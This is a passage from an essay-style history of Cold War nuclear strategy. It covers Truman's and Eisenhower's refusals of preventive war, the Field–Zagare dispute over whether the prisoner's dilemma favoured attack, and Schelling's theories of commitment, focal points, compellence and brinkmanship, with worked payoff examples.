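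Truman also kept the bombs out of military hands. He had given them to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1948 the armed services made what Wellerstein calls "a major push" to get them back. Truman resisted until 1951, when he transferred a small number. Wellerstein sees the transfer as half of an unspoken bargain, in which Truman showed support for the military while dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. Ross gives this reading in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*. He admires the book but finds it thinner on the years from 1945 to 1950, when the United States could have attacked at the least risk to itself, than on Hiroshima or Korea.

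Wellerstein's case concerns the use of atomic bombs in general, but it applies fairly directly to preventive war, since any such war would have begun with Truman releasing bombs for use on Soviet cities. Some of Truman's record fits the case less well. He approved the hydrogen bomb, and in January 1952, frustrated by the talks over Korea, he drafted an ultimatum in his private journal. In it he gave the Soviet Union ten days and named Moscow among the cities that all-out war would eliminate. He never sent the ultimatum, and he may never have been willing to order what he wrote. A year later he told Congress that atomic war was "not a possible policy for rational men".

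### Eisenhower's refusal

Eisenhower thought about the question more coldly. In September 1953 he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. If the burden drove the country towards war or dictatorship, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations was "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". This is the closest either president came to endorsing the argument in writing. But Eisenhower turned down Doolittle's ultimatum and the Advanced Study Group's proposal, and in August 1954 he told reporters that he "wouldn't even listen to anyone seriously" who came to him with such an idea.

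He doubted there would be anything to win. Even if the United States won, he said in a passage Field quotes, the destruction would leave "no possibility of our exercising a representative form of government" for at least twenty years.

The Planning Board of the National Security Council (1954) wrote the refusal into a draft of basic policy that December. The draft ruled out preventive war by the United States or its allies, and any act "intended to provoke war". Field writes that Eisenhower approved this paper in the fall of 1954, but it was still a draft when the Council met on 21 December, and the final decision could wait until January.

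The Board gave different reasons from those of 1950. It saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, agreement or large-scale military action, and it judged that neither the United States nor its major allies would accept starting such action. It expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years, and thought each side might then deter the other. It also made two arguments against provocation, in square brackets to mark wording still under discussion. Provocative acts could lose the government the public support it would need in a real war. And if Soviet leaders came to believe the United States was bent on attacking them, they might feel they had to strike first. A later National Security Council report, also from Eisenhower's presidency, repeated that preventive war was not acceptable to the United States or its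 allies.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, concludes that moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its atomic monopoly. That may be right for Truman, but NSC-68 contained a military objection that would have been enough on its own. By 1954 that objection was weaker, because American bombers could do far more damage. Eisenhower still refused to start a preventive war, and his recorded reasons were mostly about consequences: a ruined country, lost allies and nothing useful to do with a victory.

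### Field's argument from the prisoner's dilemma

Field starts from the fact that the war von Neumann expected never came. He accepts the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the Cold War, at least so long as a first strike has some chance of destroying the other side's weapons or its will to retaliate. In that game, attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Repeated play can make cooperation rational, because a player who attacks today can expect punishment tomorrow. Field rejects that solution because, he argues, a nuclear war would leave no second round.

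Rational players would therefore have attacked if they were "self-regarding," Field's term for caring only about their own material interests and survival. Since neither superpower attacked, he infers that their leaders were not both rational and self-regarding.

Field supports this with a hypothetical American submarine commander who learns that Soviet missiles have destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and is ordered to fire on Soviet cities and kill thirty million people. Firing will save no American, and a reputation for toughness will no longer be useful. A purely self-regarding commander has no reason to fire, and a Soviet planner who knows this need not fear retaliation. On this view, deterrence requires states to hold back from attacking and to be willing to take revenge when it brings them nothing, and self-interest can justify neither. Field thinks deterrence works because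 evolution gave most people both tendencies, not because people are entirely rational. He cites experiments in which many subjects cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

### Did von Neumann think in these terms?

Field calls it "indisputable" that von Neumann saw the confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma. His evidence is the remark about bombing at one o'clock, the 1951 letter to Strauss, and a recollection by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam recalled that von Neumann, near death, was certain that a nuclear war would come and kill everyone. None of this evidence includes any mention of a game, and the belief Putnam described hardly seems consistent with recommending a war that one side could win.

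Zagare points out that Field's main source on the subject, William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, contradicts him. Poundstone thought it unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 explicitly saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If von Neumann had any game in mind, Poundstone thought a zero-sum game more plausible, which the prisoner's dilemma is not. The dates also count against Field. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950. By Blair's account, von Neumann had wanted to strike before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons, which means before August 1949, so he can't have derived that view from the prisoner's dilemma.

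Zagare guesses that von Neumann was probably thinking of Chicken, where the player who moves first wins, but no document supports that guess either. Field's theoretical claim is that rational players should have attacked if the Cold War really was a prisoner's dilemma, and this does not depend on what von Neumann believed.

### Moving first in the prisoner's dilemma

Zagare's next objection is that the prisoner's dilemma cannot justify a rush to strike first. In the ordinary version no one moves first. Suppose instead that State A chooses, State B sees the choice, and B then responds. B now needs a plan for each of A's moves, which gives it four possible plans:

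| | B waits whatever A does | B attacks whatever A does | B copies A | B does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

If A has waited, B gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If A has attacked, B gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. B therefore does better by attacking in either case. A can work this out in advance, and so expects 1 from waiting and 2 from attacking. A attacks, then B does, and both get 2, the same result as when they chose at the same time.

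Zagare concludes that a policy of striking first "cannot be logically derived" from the game. The table supports only part of that conclusion. Attacking is A's better choice, because 2 is better than 1, and Zagare agrees that rational players should choose their dominant strategies. But A cannot win by moving first. The attack leads to a war that both sides rank third out of four outcomes, and A would do no worse if both attacked simultaneously. So the prisoner's dilemma supports Field's claim that rational players attack, but gives no reason to attack at one o'clock rather than five. Justifying the hurry in von Neumann's remark requires some other assumption, such as that an early strike would disarm the enemy or that the enemy was growing stronger.

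### Adding retaliation

Zagare then gives both sides the chance to retaliate, which the ordinary prisoner's dilemma leaves out, in a game he developed with the mathematician Marc Kilgour. Each side first chooses to wait or attack, without knowing the other's choice. If only one attacks, the other then decides whether to retaliate, and retaliation turns the attacker's victory into a general war. The payoffs are still those of the prisoner's dilemma. Leaving out a duplicate plan for each side, the game looks like this:

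| | B waits and never retaliates | B waits but retaliates if attacked | B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits and never retaliates** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A waits but retaliates if attacked** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Attacking is no longer dominant, because against an opponent who will retaliate, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by attacking. There are now two stable results. Both sides attack, or both wait, ready to retaliate, and neither can gain by changing its plan. The threat behind the peaceful result is credible, because a state that has been attacked gets 2 by retaliating and only 1 by doing nothing. Game theorists call such a result subgame perfect, meaning that each player would want to carry out its threat if attacked.

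The peaceful result is also the more plausible choice for rational players. Retaliating is never worse than failing to retaliate, and is sometimes better. If each side assumes the other will retaliate, waiting is never worse than attacking, and it is better whenever the opponent also waits. Mutual deterrence can therefore be rational even for players with the preferences Field attributes to the superpowers.

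Zagare's strongest point is that Field's case is inconsistent. Field uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that rational states attack, and in that game a victim prefers general war to unanswered defeat. He also argues that rational victims do not retaliate, which requires a victim to prefer defeat to general war, as in Chicken. Field might answer that the two outcomes are equal for the submarine commander, since firing gains nothing. But a rational commander who is indifferent could just as well fire as not, so a Soviet planner could not count on him to hold back.

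Zagare's table has a weakness too, because it assumes that the victim can always retaliate in full, while Field's condition was that a first strike might prevent this. If one treats the ranks as exact values and supposes that a first strike disarms the victim with probability q, attacking a state that would otherwise retaliate yields 4 with probability q and 2 otherwise. Waiting yields a certain 3, so attacking is better on average only if q is more than one half. If general war is instead worth −20, and unanswered defeat even less, q must be more than 23/24, or about 96 per cent, which is far more than Field's "some possibility" of disarming the enemy.

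In 1948 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have answered an atomic attack with them. Deterrence in Zagare's sense therefore did not protect it from such an attack, though its army in Europe may have. Zagare and Kilgour also studied a version in which neither side is sure that the other will retaliate. They found three kinds of equilibrium consistent with peace, including one in which peace always holds. Zagare adds that this shows mutual deterrence can be rational, not that it is robust.

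### Whether attack was really the best outcome

Neither Field nor Zagare tests the assumption that a successful surprise attack (ranked 4) is better than peace (ranked 3). The presidential records describe expected outcomes that their writers would not have ranked above peace. NSC-68 predicted that the United States would lose Western Europe if it attacked the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower expected even a victory to end representative government at home for a generation.

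If peace gets 4 and a successful surprise attack gets 3, with the other ranks unchanged, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does best by matching the other, waiting if the other waits and attacking if it attacks. Peace and war are both equilibria, and the danger is that each side attacks because it fears the other is about to. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes exactly these preferences, in which each side prefers peace to war but would rather start a war than have the enemy start it, yet it calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, as many writers do. The Planning Board's worry in 1954 about frightening the Soviet leaders into an attack fits this game, as does Schelling's later model of surprise attack.

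With these preferences, a government that cared only about its own country could rationally refuse preventive war. Field is therefore wrong to infer from the absence of war that the leaders were not self-regarding. But he is partly right about their motives. Truman's horror at killing civilians and the "morally corrosive" passage in NSC-68 suggest that American restraint had sources other than material interest. Here Zagare and Field disagree more about the meaning of "rational" than about Truman. Zagare would treat the horror as lowering the payoff for attacking and call the choice rational, while Field would call it a departure from rationality because his definition of rationality includes self-regard.

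### Whether game theory made its users hawkish

The advocates of preventive war mostly used a simpler argument that needs no game theory. Suppose that war now would cause one unit of destruction and war in ten years would cause ten. If early war removes the danger for good, it means less expected destruction whenever the chance of the later war is above one in ten. Russell's comparison of a quick victory with a frightful one has this form, and so does von Neumann's belief that a total war was very probably coming. Every number in the argument is open to dispute. The drafters of NSC-68 thought that war now would be very destructive, that victory would not settle the conflict, and that rearmament could make a later war less likely. Field says that the case for striking hardly depends on how likely the enemy's attack is, but that can be true only while striking would bring little destruction.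 Once the Soviet Union could devastate American cities, war now might be nearly as destructive as war later, and the argument worked only for people who were almost certain that war was coming.

Groves was an engineer, Matthews a lawyer and banker, Laurence a journalist and Doolittle an airman. None of them needed game theory to reach his conclusion. Von Neumann and Williams are the only advocates on Field's list with a serious connection to the theory, and both worked closely with the Air Force, where enthusiasm for striking first was strong anyway. Other people who knew the theory took the opposite view. Anatol Rapoport, one of its most prominent practitioners, became a leading critic of nuclear strategy. Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, thought some of Schelling's advice about winning nuclear crises would be dangerous if it influenced policy. In Field's reading, Schelling himself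 assumed in his work on deterrence that the United States would not start a war.

Field also makes a more modest claim that is harder to dismiss. He thinks advocates of attack have a rhetorical advantage among people who pride themselves on hard logic, because they can present their policy as the only rational one and their opponents as sentimental. This may well have happened at RAND. To show that it affected policy, one would need a record of an official who moved towards preventive war after someone explained the theory to him. Field cites no such record, and neither the proposals he quotes nor the Council papers that rejected preventive war contain any game theory.

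## Schelling's theory of bargaining and commitment, 1956–1966

Preventive war is a way to take away an opponent's power to act. Schelling studied governments that leave each other that power and try to influence how the other uses it. Schelling (1960) reprinted his 1956 article, "An Essay on Bargaining", in *The Strategy of Conflict*, his first book on strategy. In the book, he treated most conflicts, including wars and threats of war, as bargaining, because each side's success depends on what the other decides to do. He compared war to a strike, which can succeed without taking place.

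### Why bargainers settle where they do

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its owner would sell for anything above $15,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If the buyer insists on $16,000, the owner should accept rather than lose the sale, and if the owner insists on $19,000, the buyer should accept for the same reason. Within such a range, Schelling wrote, "There is no resting place." Each will give way only if he thinks the other will not, and the other's decision depends in turn on what he expects the first to do.

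People nevertheless agree on prices. Schelling thought that strength, wealth and cleverness, which are usually said to get a bargainer the better deal, often had the opposite effect. A government too weak to collect its own taxes may get foreign aid that a competent one would be refused, and a negotiator with full authority to make concessions will find the other side asking for them. To explain how people reach agreement, Schelling looked to moves that limit a bargainer's own choices and to details of the situation that lead both parties to expect the same result.

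### Commitment

A commitment is a move that visibly removes or penalises one's own later choices. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the owner would sell for as little as $15,000. The buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000, so the owner can see that he would rather walk away. The owner can then sell for $16,000 or not sell, and at that price the buyer gets $4,000 of the $5,000 gain from the sale. If the owner had bound himself first to $19,000, he would have got the $4,000.

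Schelling pointed out that the owner can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, since the third person collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people at once. A commitment has to be hard to undo as well as visible, and Schelling admitted that most real ones are uncertain on both counts. For example, union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may persuade their members that the firm can pay $2, so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they settled for less. The employer has to guess whether the members would really replace them.

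Chicken shows both the power and the danger of commitment. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window while the other is watching, the other must either give way, ranked 2, or collide, ranked 1, so the first driver wins. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, even though either would have won by doing it alone.

We can put the danger in figures if we treat the ranks as exact values. Suppose a driver must decide whether to commit himself before he can see what the other has done. The other driver has already committed himself with probability *p*, and otherwise will swerve. Committing yields 4 for a win or 1 for a collision, an average of 4 − 3*p*. Swerving yields 3 if the other driver swerves too and 2 if he does not, an average of 3 − *p*. Committing is better only if *p* is below one half. If a collision is worth −9, as a nuclear war might be, *p*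 must be below one in twelve. Schelling made the same point without algebra when he argued that the fear that both sides will commit themselves discourages each from doing so.

### Threats and promises

Unlike the driver without a steering wheel, who is bound to one course whatever happens, a government that wants to deter an attack must commit itself to fight if the other side attacks and to hold back otherwise. But like the submarine commander in Field's example, it may have no reason to carry out the threat after the attack. Schelling thought massive retaliation, the policy of answering aggression with large-scale nuclear attack, had this defect when the aggression was small.

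One way to make a threat believable is to divide it into parts. If a donor threatens to end all aid to a country that misuses it, the country may not believe the threat, because the break would hurt both governments. If the donor instead cuts a little aid for each small misuse, the first cuts do little harm to either government and make the later ones believable.

Promises raise the same problem. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve might free his victim if he could be sure the victim would not go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but neither of them can make the promise binding. Schelling suggested that the victim might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence. Dividing the exchange into parts helps here too. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may be tempted to let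 the other pay first and then cheat. If they pay in small alternating instalments, neither risks losing more than one instalment.

A threat must come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. A man told he will be shot if he takes another step has no reason to stop unless he believes stopping will save him. Similarly, if a country can destroy its opponent's weapons in a surprise attack, its deterrent threats may backfire, because the opponent may expect to be attacked even if it complies.

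### Focal points

Two sides may still agree when neither has committed itself or when they cannot talk. Schelling tested this with puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of a few dozen people. He asked them where and when they would go in New York to meet a stranger who was trying to make the same choice. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many of them lived in New Haven, whose trains arrive at that station, so people from elsewhere might have chosen differently. In another puzzle, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 and received that amount only if their claims totaled no more than $100. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, since a player who asks for more gets nothing. Players cannot choose among these equilibria by logic alone, yet 36 of 40 people wrote $50.

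Schelling argued that some outcomes stand out, and that each person picks the one he expects the other to expect. These outcomes, now called focal points, can be unfair. In one game, players A, B and C each had to write their three letters in the same order without conferring. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Alphabetical order was the worst for C, but 14 of the 16 people playing C wrote it, as did 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. One A, one B and one C drawn at random would all have written it 55 per cent of the time. If everyone had chosen an order at random, the three would have agreed about 3 per cent of the time.

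Other results were weaker than Schelling made them sound. In a two-person game, matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads, which Schelling called substantially better than random. At those rates, players would match 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if they tossed coins. Compared with tossing coins, the A's would gain about 40 cents on average and the B's almost nothing.

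Schelling needed a further argument to apply focal points to face-to-face negotiation, because people who can talk have less need to guess. He pointed out how often real negotiators split the difference, choose round numbers or copy an earlier settlement. These habits fit his theory, but a simple liking for fairness could also explain them, and his puzzles could not distinguish between the two explanations.

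### Tacit bargaining and limits in war

Governments at war can seldom negotiate openly, but they watch and adjust to each other's actions. Schelling called this tacit bargaining. He gave some subjects a map with a river on it and asked them to act as rival commanders. Each had to draw a line for his troops to occupy, and they would avoid a battle only if their lines matched. About six in ten on each side drew the line along the river. When Schelling paired off those who had ignored the river, only one pair in 56 had drawn the same line.

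Schelling thought the same process explained why some wars stay limited. In Korea both sides treated the Yalu river, the border with China, as a significant line, and the United States used no atomic weapons. In the Second World War the main powers did not use poison gas against each other's armies in Europe. He argued that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A treaty of 1925 had already banned the use of gas, and both sides feared retaliation, so this was not purely a case of tacit agreement.

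The argument applies with more force to nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s American engineers had made some small enough for battlefield use, and many officers saw no reason to treat them differently from powerful artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference was small. But a government that wanted to allow "a few" nuclear weapons would have to choose a number, a maximum size and a list of permitted targets, and its enemy would have to guess the same ones in the middle of a war. A limit of five kilotons is no more obvious than six, and ten weapons no more obvious than twelve. If one side slightly exceeds such a limit, the other cannot tell whether the limit has changed or no longer exists. Zero is the only number that needs no explanation. Schelling suggested testing this by asking people to separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, with a prize if they matched. He predicted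 that they would match only on simple limits, but reported no results.

### American troops in Berlin and Europe

Schelling applied commitment to American alliances in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but the Soviet Union might well doubt that it would risk its own cities for West Berlin, which lay more than a hundred miles inside communist East Germany. The Western garrison of about 12,000 soldiers, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling wrote of these soldiers, "Bluntly, they can die." If Soviet troops killed thousands of Americans, no president could easily treat the matter as closed, and Soviet leaders knew it. The garrison therefore made it harder for the American government to back down, as the bet had for the house buyer.

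The same reasoning lay behind the American divisions in West Germany. When the Truman administration asked Congress to approve sending them, it argued that they would leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that the United States would be involved in a European war. Officials therefore understood the idea before Schelling published on it. He added a general account of why it worked and when it would fail.

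One condition was that the troops leave the other side with the last decision before a clash. Schelling borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the driver who could still have prevented an accident is responsible for it. The garrison in West Berlin had only to stay, so Soviet forces would have had to attack to remove it. It also had to be clear what the commitment covered. American promises about the city as a whole were vague, and when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, the Western governments chose to read them as not requiring force.

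An ally can also use commitment to trap its protector. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, moved many of his best soldiers to Quemoy, an island just off the communist mainland, where they could hardly have been evacuated under fire. The American government had promised to defend Taiwan but had little wish to fight for Quemoy. Once the soldiers were there, it could not easily let the island fall.

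Schelling wrote that the Berlin garrison could apparently hold off the entire Red Army. The evidence is that the army did not attack, but it also would not have attacked if Soviet leaders had never wanted to. Later in the chapter, he conceded that when a deterrent threat succeeds, nobody can prove what it prevented.

### Whether a reputation for resolve matters

Troops made the American commitment to Berlin tangible, but in most other places the United States relied on its reputation. *The Art of Commitment* gives a strong version of the argument for protecting that reputation: if the Soviet Union frightened the Americans out of one place, its leaders would stop believing American threats about others. Schelling thought this was the main reason the United States was committed in many of the places it defended.

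Later political scientists tested Schelling's claim, and some rejected it. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how governments judged their opponents' threats in several crises, including those over Berlin between 1958 and 1961. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the West to leave the city and let them pass. On Schelling's reasoning, American and British officials should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press found that they did not, because they judged Khrushchev by his current military power, which was growing, and by what was at stake for him.

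The main reply to Press is that a government known for resolve may face fewer challenges than one known for giving way, and a study of crises alone misses the challenges that never came. In 2015, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered Press with statistics on disputes between states over a long period, and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged afterwards. The finding is not conclusive, because these countries may differ from others in ways the statistics miss, such as being weaker than they look, but it makes it hard to say that reputation has no effect.

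Neither result supports the strongest version of Schelling's claim, that a retreat anywhere weakens threats everywhere. But much of his theory does not depend on that claim. The house buyer's bet works even if the owner knows nothing of the buyer's past, and a garrison would also work against an enemy who knew nothing of the defender's past.

### Salami tactics and compellence

An opponent who cannot challenge a commitment openly may wear it away through a series of small violations, a method known as salami tactics. Schelling compared it to a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts to wade. Each step is not much worse than what his parents have just allowed. A government can do the same with small border violations, each too minor to be worth a war. Schelling suggested that a defender who could not draw a precise line might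 do well to react harshly now and then to a trivial violation, so that the other side could never be sure which ones were safe.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence from "compellence", a word he coined for threats meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing something. A driver can deter another car from using a road by parking across the road and waiting, but to compel a parked car to move, he has to drive at it, too fast to stop but with enough warning for its owner to get out of the way.

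Schelling gave several reasons why compellence is usually harder:

- A deterrent threat can stand for ever, but a demand for action needs a deadline, and the other side must be able to meet it.
- "Stay where you are" is clear, while "go back" raises the question of how far.
- The opponent must believe that giving way will end the pressure and not invite a new demand.
- A government that never attacks can say it never meant to, but one that withdraws under threat has visibly submitted.

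Schelling's best example of compellence was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American warnings had failed to deter the Soviet Union from sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, so Kennedy had to compel it to remove them. He sent the navy to stop further Soviet arms shipments. The blockade could not remove the missiles already there, but it put American ships in position and left Soviet leaders about two days to decide whether to run into them. Schelling admired how this turned a compellent threat into something closer to a deterrent one. When he wrote, the public did not know that Kennedy had also privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, though Schelling mentioned the widespread suspicion of a bargain. The promise makes the crisis a weaker example of compellence by threat alone. Schelling also discussed the American bombing of North Vietnam, which began in early 1965,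 as an attempt at compellence.

### The rationality of irrationality

A threat too destructive for any sensible person to carry out may still be credible if the opponent doubts that the person making it is sensible. Schelling gave the example of a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money, Schelling wrote, "if his eyes are bloodshot". Kahn called this the rationality of irrationality, meaning that it can be rational to seem irrational or even to make oneself so. In 1517, Machiavelli had recommended pretending to be mad.

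Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, developed the idea further in a series of Boston lectures called "The Art of Coercion" in March 1959, including one on "The Political Uses of Madness". Ellsberg analysed blackmail by asking how large a risk the victim would run before giving in. Suppose the victim would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if punished. He should give in if he thinks the chance of punishment is above one in ten. The blackmailer therefore only has to convince the victim that he might be mad enough to carry out the threat. Schelling took the related idea of threatening a risk of war, rather than war itself, much further.

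Schelling, however, saw little value in madness as a strategy for the American government. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling replied that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence ought to have something "a little less idiosyncratic". A government that had to look responsible to its voters and allies could not keep acting mad. He preferred arrangements such as the Berlin garrison, which would make even a calm president likely to respond.

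The best-known believer in the method was Richard Nixon. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled in a 1978 memoir that Nixon called it the "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was so obsessed with communism that he might use nuclear weapons, and he expected them to beg for peace within days. In October 1969 he secretly put American forces on alert, and for three days eighteen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patterns near Soviet territory. North Vietnam made no concession. Nixon may have had another purpose. The Soviet Union and China seemed close to war that autumn, and the alert could have been a warning to the Soviets not to attack China.

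The idea could have reached Nixon from Ellsberg through Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. Ellsberg said he had repeated some of his lectures to a Harvard seminar that Kissinger ran. But Haldeman placed his conversation with Nixon in the 1968 campaign, before Nixon had hired Kissinger. The historian Jeffrey Kimball concludes that Nixon reached the idea by himself, partly from watching how Eisenhower ended the Korean War. Ellsberg may have had access to Kissinger, but nothing shows that Nixon adopted the idea from Ellsberg, still less from Schelling.

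Most scholars who have studied the method think it usually fails. The political scientists Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge give three reasons: opponents miss the signal, do not believe it, or believe it but see no point in giving in to someone so unpredictable. Schelling's account of compellence predicts the third failure. A threat works only if the opponent trusts the promise that he will be spared if he gives in, and a leader who has persuaded others that he is mad has also given them reason to doubt his promises.

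### Schelling as a game theorist

Schelling wanted to change game theory as well as use it. One of his arguments concerned a problem Nash had studied, in which two people with equal rights to speak and refuse must agree how to divide a sum of money or get nothing. Nash had assumed that the players differ only in their payoffs. Schelling asked how such a game would end. Suppose only the offers standing when a bell rings at midnight count. Changing an offer takes time, so there is a last moment at which either player can begin to do it, and both must decide then without knowing the other's final offer. Any player who dislikes the way the talks are going can wait for that moment, so open bargaining turns into silent bargaining at the end, where focal points may decide the result.

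This is a serious theoretical argument but not a theorem, and Schelling proved few theorems. Reviewing the book, Rapoport called it "a contribution to the problem of linking game-theoretical concepts with other concepts", rather than to game theory as specialists understood it. Field quotes this with approval and thinks the Nobel committee exaggerated when it credited Schelling with developing the theory further. Field is right if theorems are the measure. But Schelling had seen that a threat is worthless if its maker would not want to carry it out, and that a player can make a threat credible by changing his own incentives beforehand. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten put the first point in mathematical form, and it became the idea of subgame perfection.

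Schelling doubted that mathematics could supply what strategists needed. He wrote in 1960 that nobody could work out by pure deduction how to play well in mixed-motive games, because success depends on what people notice and expect, which has to be discovered by experiment. In a 1980 preface he said he had been mistaken to hope that game theorists would turn to practical problems. Policy journals had adopted a few words of jargon and little else, and one editor had made him remove some two-by-two tables for fear of intimidating readers.

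The reader who pleased Schelling most was John Strachey, a former British war minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him how much *The Strategy of Conflict* had helped, and Schelling tried to guess which of his more sophisticated ideas had done it. It was the simplest one, that the interests enemies share can be inseparable from their conflict. Strachey had known that enemies could have interests in common but had always supposed that these could be separated from the conflict.

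## Schelling's theory of brinkmanship and the evidence on it

A government's threat to start a war that would destroy it is hard to believe. Binding commitments such as the Berlin garrison make the threat more believable, but no government wants to bind itself so tightly that a misunderstanding would force it to start a nuclear war. In the eighth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed an alternative he called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

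### Losing control on purpose

Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one refuses to row. If the other threatens to capsize the boat and drown them both, he will not sound convincing. If he starts rocking it, both are in some danger until the first man picks up his oars. The man rocking the boat only has to accept a small chance of drowning, which a sensible person might do, and never has to decide to drown.

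Governments engage in brinkmanship when they blockade a port, send troops into a disputed area or put bombers on alert. Any of these steps could lead to general war without anyone choosing it. Schelling listed possible causes, including mechanical failure, a false alarm, an officer's panic or mischief, and a misreading of what the enemy is about to do. He added that even a calm and orderly government cannot fully predict its own behaviour in a crisis, because its decision may depend on who happens to be in the room or which studies the staff have finished.

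Such a threat can work even if the enemy does not believe that anyone wants war. It also keeps its force if the enemy defies it once and nothing happens, because escaping war once does not show that defying the threat again would be safe.

Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He distinguished this from simply keeping the enemy guessing. If a president says that he may or may not retaliate, and the choice remains his, the enemy can guess that he will prefer not to when the time comes. At least part of the uncertainty has to lie outside the president's control. Schelling therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope rather than a cliff edge, where a person could choose whether to jump. As the slope gets steeper, he may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him.

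The idea changed Schelling's view of the American troops in Europe. He argued that they could deter an attack even if they were likely to lose a limited war, because any fighting would raise the chance of a nuclear war that neither side could rule out. He compared them to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger grew as the enemy advanced. He also thought that the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky, but he offered this as an opinion and cited no evidence of Soviet thinking.

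### How much risk each side will bear

Suppose a challenger demands that a defender give up some position. In this invented example, each side would lose 1,000 in a war, the defender would lose 10 by giving way, and the challenger would lose 15 by dropping the demand. Each side compares conceding with running a single risk of war and getting its way if war does not come. The defender should give way if the risk is above 1 per cent, because the risk multiplied by 1,000 is then more than 10. The challenger should press on if the risk is below 1.5 per cent, because the risk multiplied by 1,000 is then less than 15.

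| Risk of war | Expected cost to each side | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | Stands firm | Willing to run the risk |
| 1.2% | 12 | Gives way | Willing to run the risk |
| 2% | 20 | Would give way if it believed the threat | Unwilling |
| 100% | 1,000 | Would give way if it believed the threat | Unwilling |

A threat of certain war fails because the defender knows the challenger would not accept a loss of 1,000 to avoid a loss of 15. A 1.2 per cent risk of war works because it gives the challenger an expected loss of only 12, which it will accept to avoid losing 15, but is more risk than the defender will accept.

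This is Ellsberg's blackmail calculation applied to both sides. Each side's limit, often called its critical risk, is its loss from conceding divided by its loss from war. If war became ten times as destructive, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.15 per cent, and the challenger would still win. More destructive weapons should therefore make both governments more cautious without changing which one gives way.

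Schelling had another reason for keeping the risk small, which holds even if the defender would believe a threat of certain war. The defender may fail to comply for reasons unrelated to the size of the threat, such as misreading the message or being unable to control its allies. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this. A challenger committed to certain war would lose 100 on average, more than the 15 it would lose by dropping the demand. If it instead threatened a 1.2 per cent risk of war, and dropped the demand when that failed, it would lose less than 3 on average.

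The calculation becomes harder if the risk continues day after day. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a war if the wrong number comes up. The box's owner could not switch it off, but real governments can usually call off their blockades and alerts, and the other side may hope to outlast them. Suppose the challenger can switch off the box, and the daily risk of war is 0.2 per cent, an expected loss of 2 a day to each side. The defender should hold out if it expects the challenger to switch off the box in fewer than five days, and the challenger should keep it running if it expects the defender to yield within seven. The days already survived do not affect either decision, so each side can go on expecting the other to give in.

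### When the two sides misjudge each other

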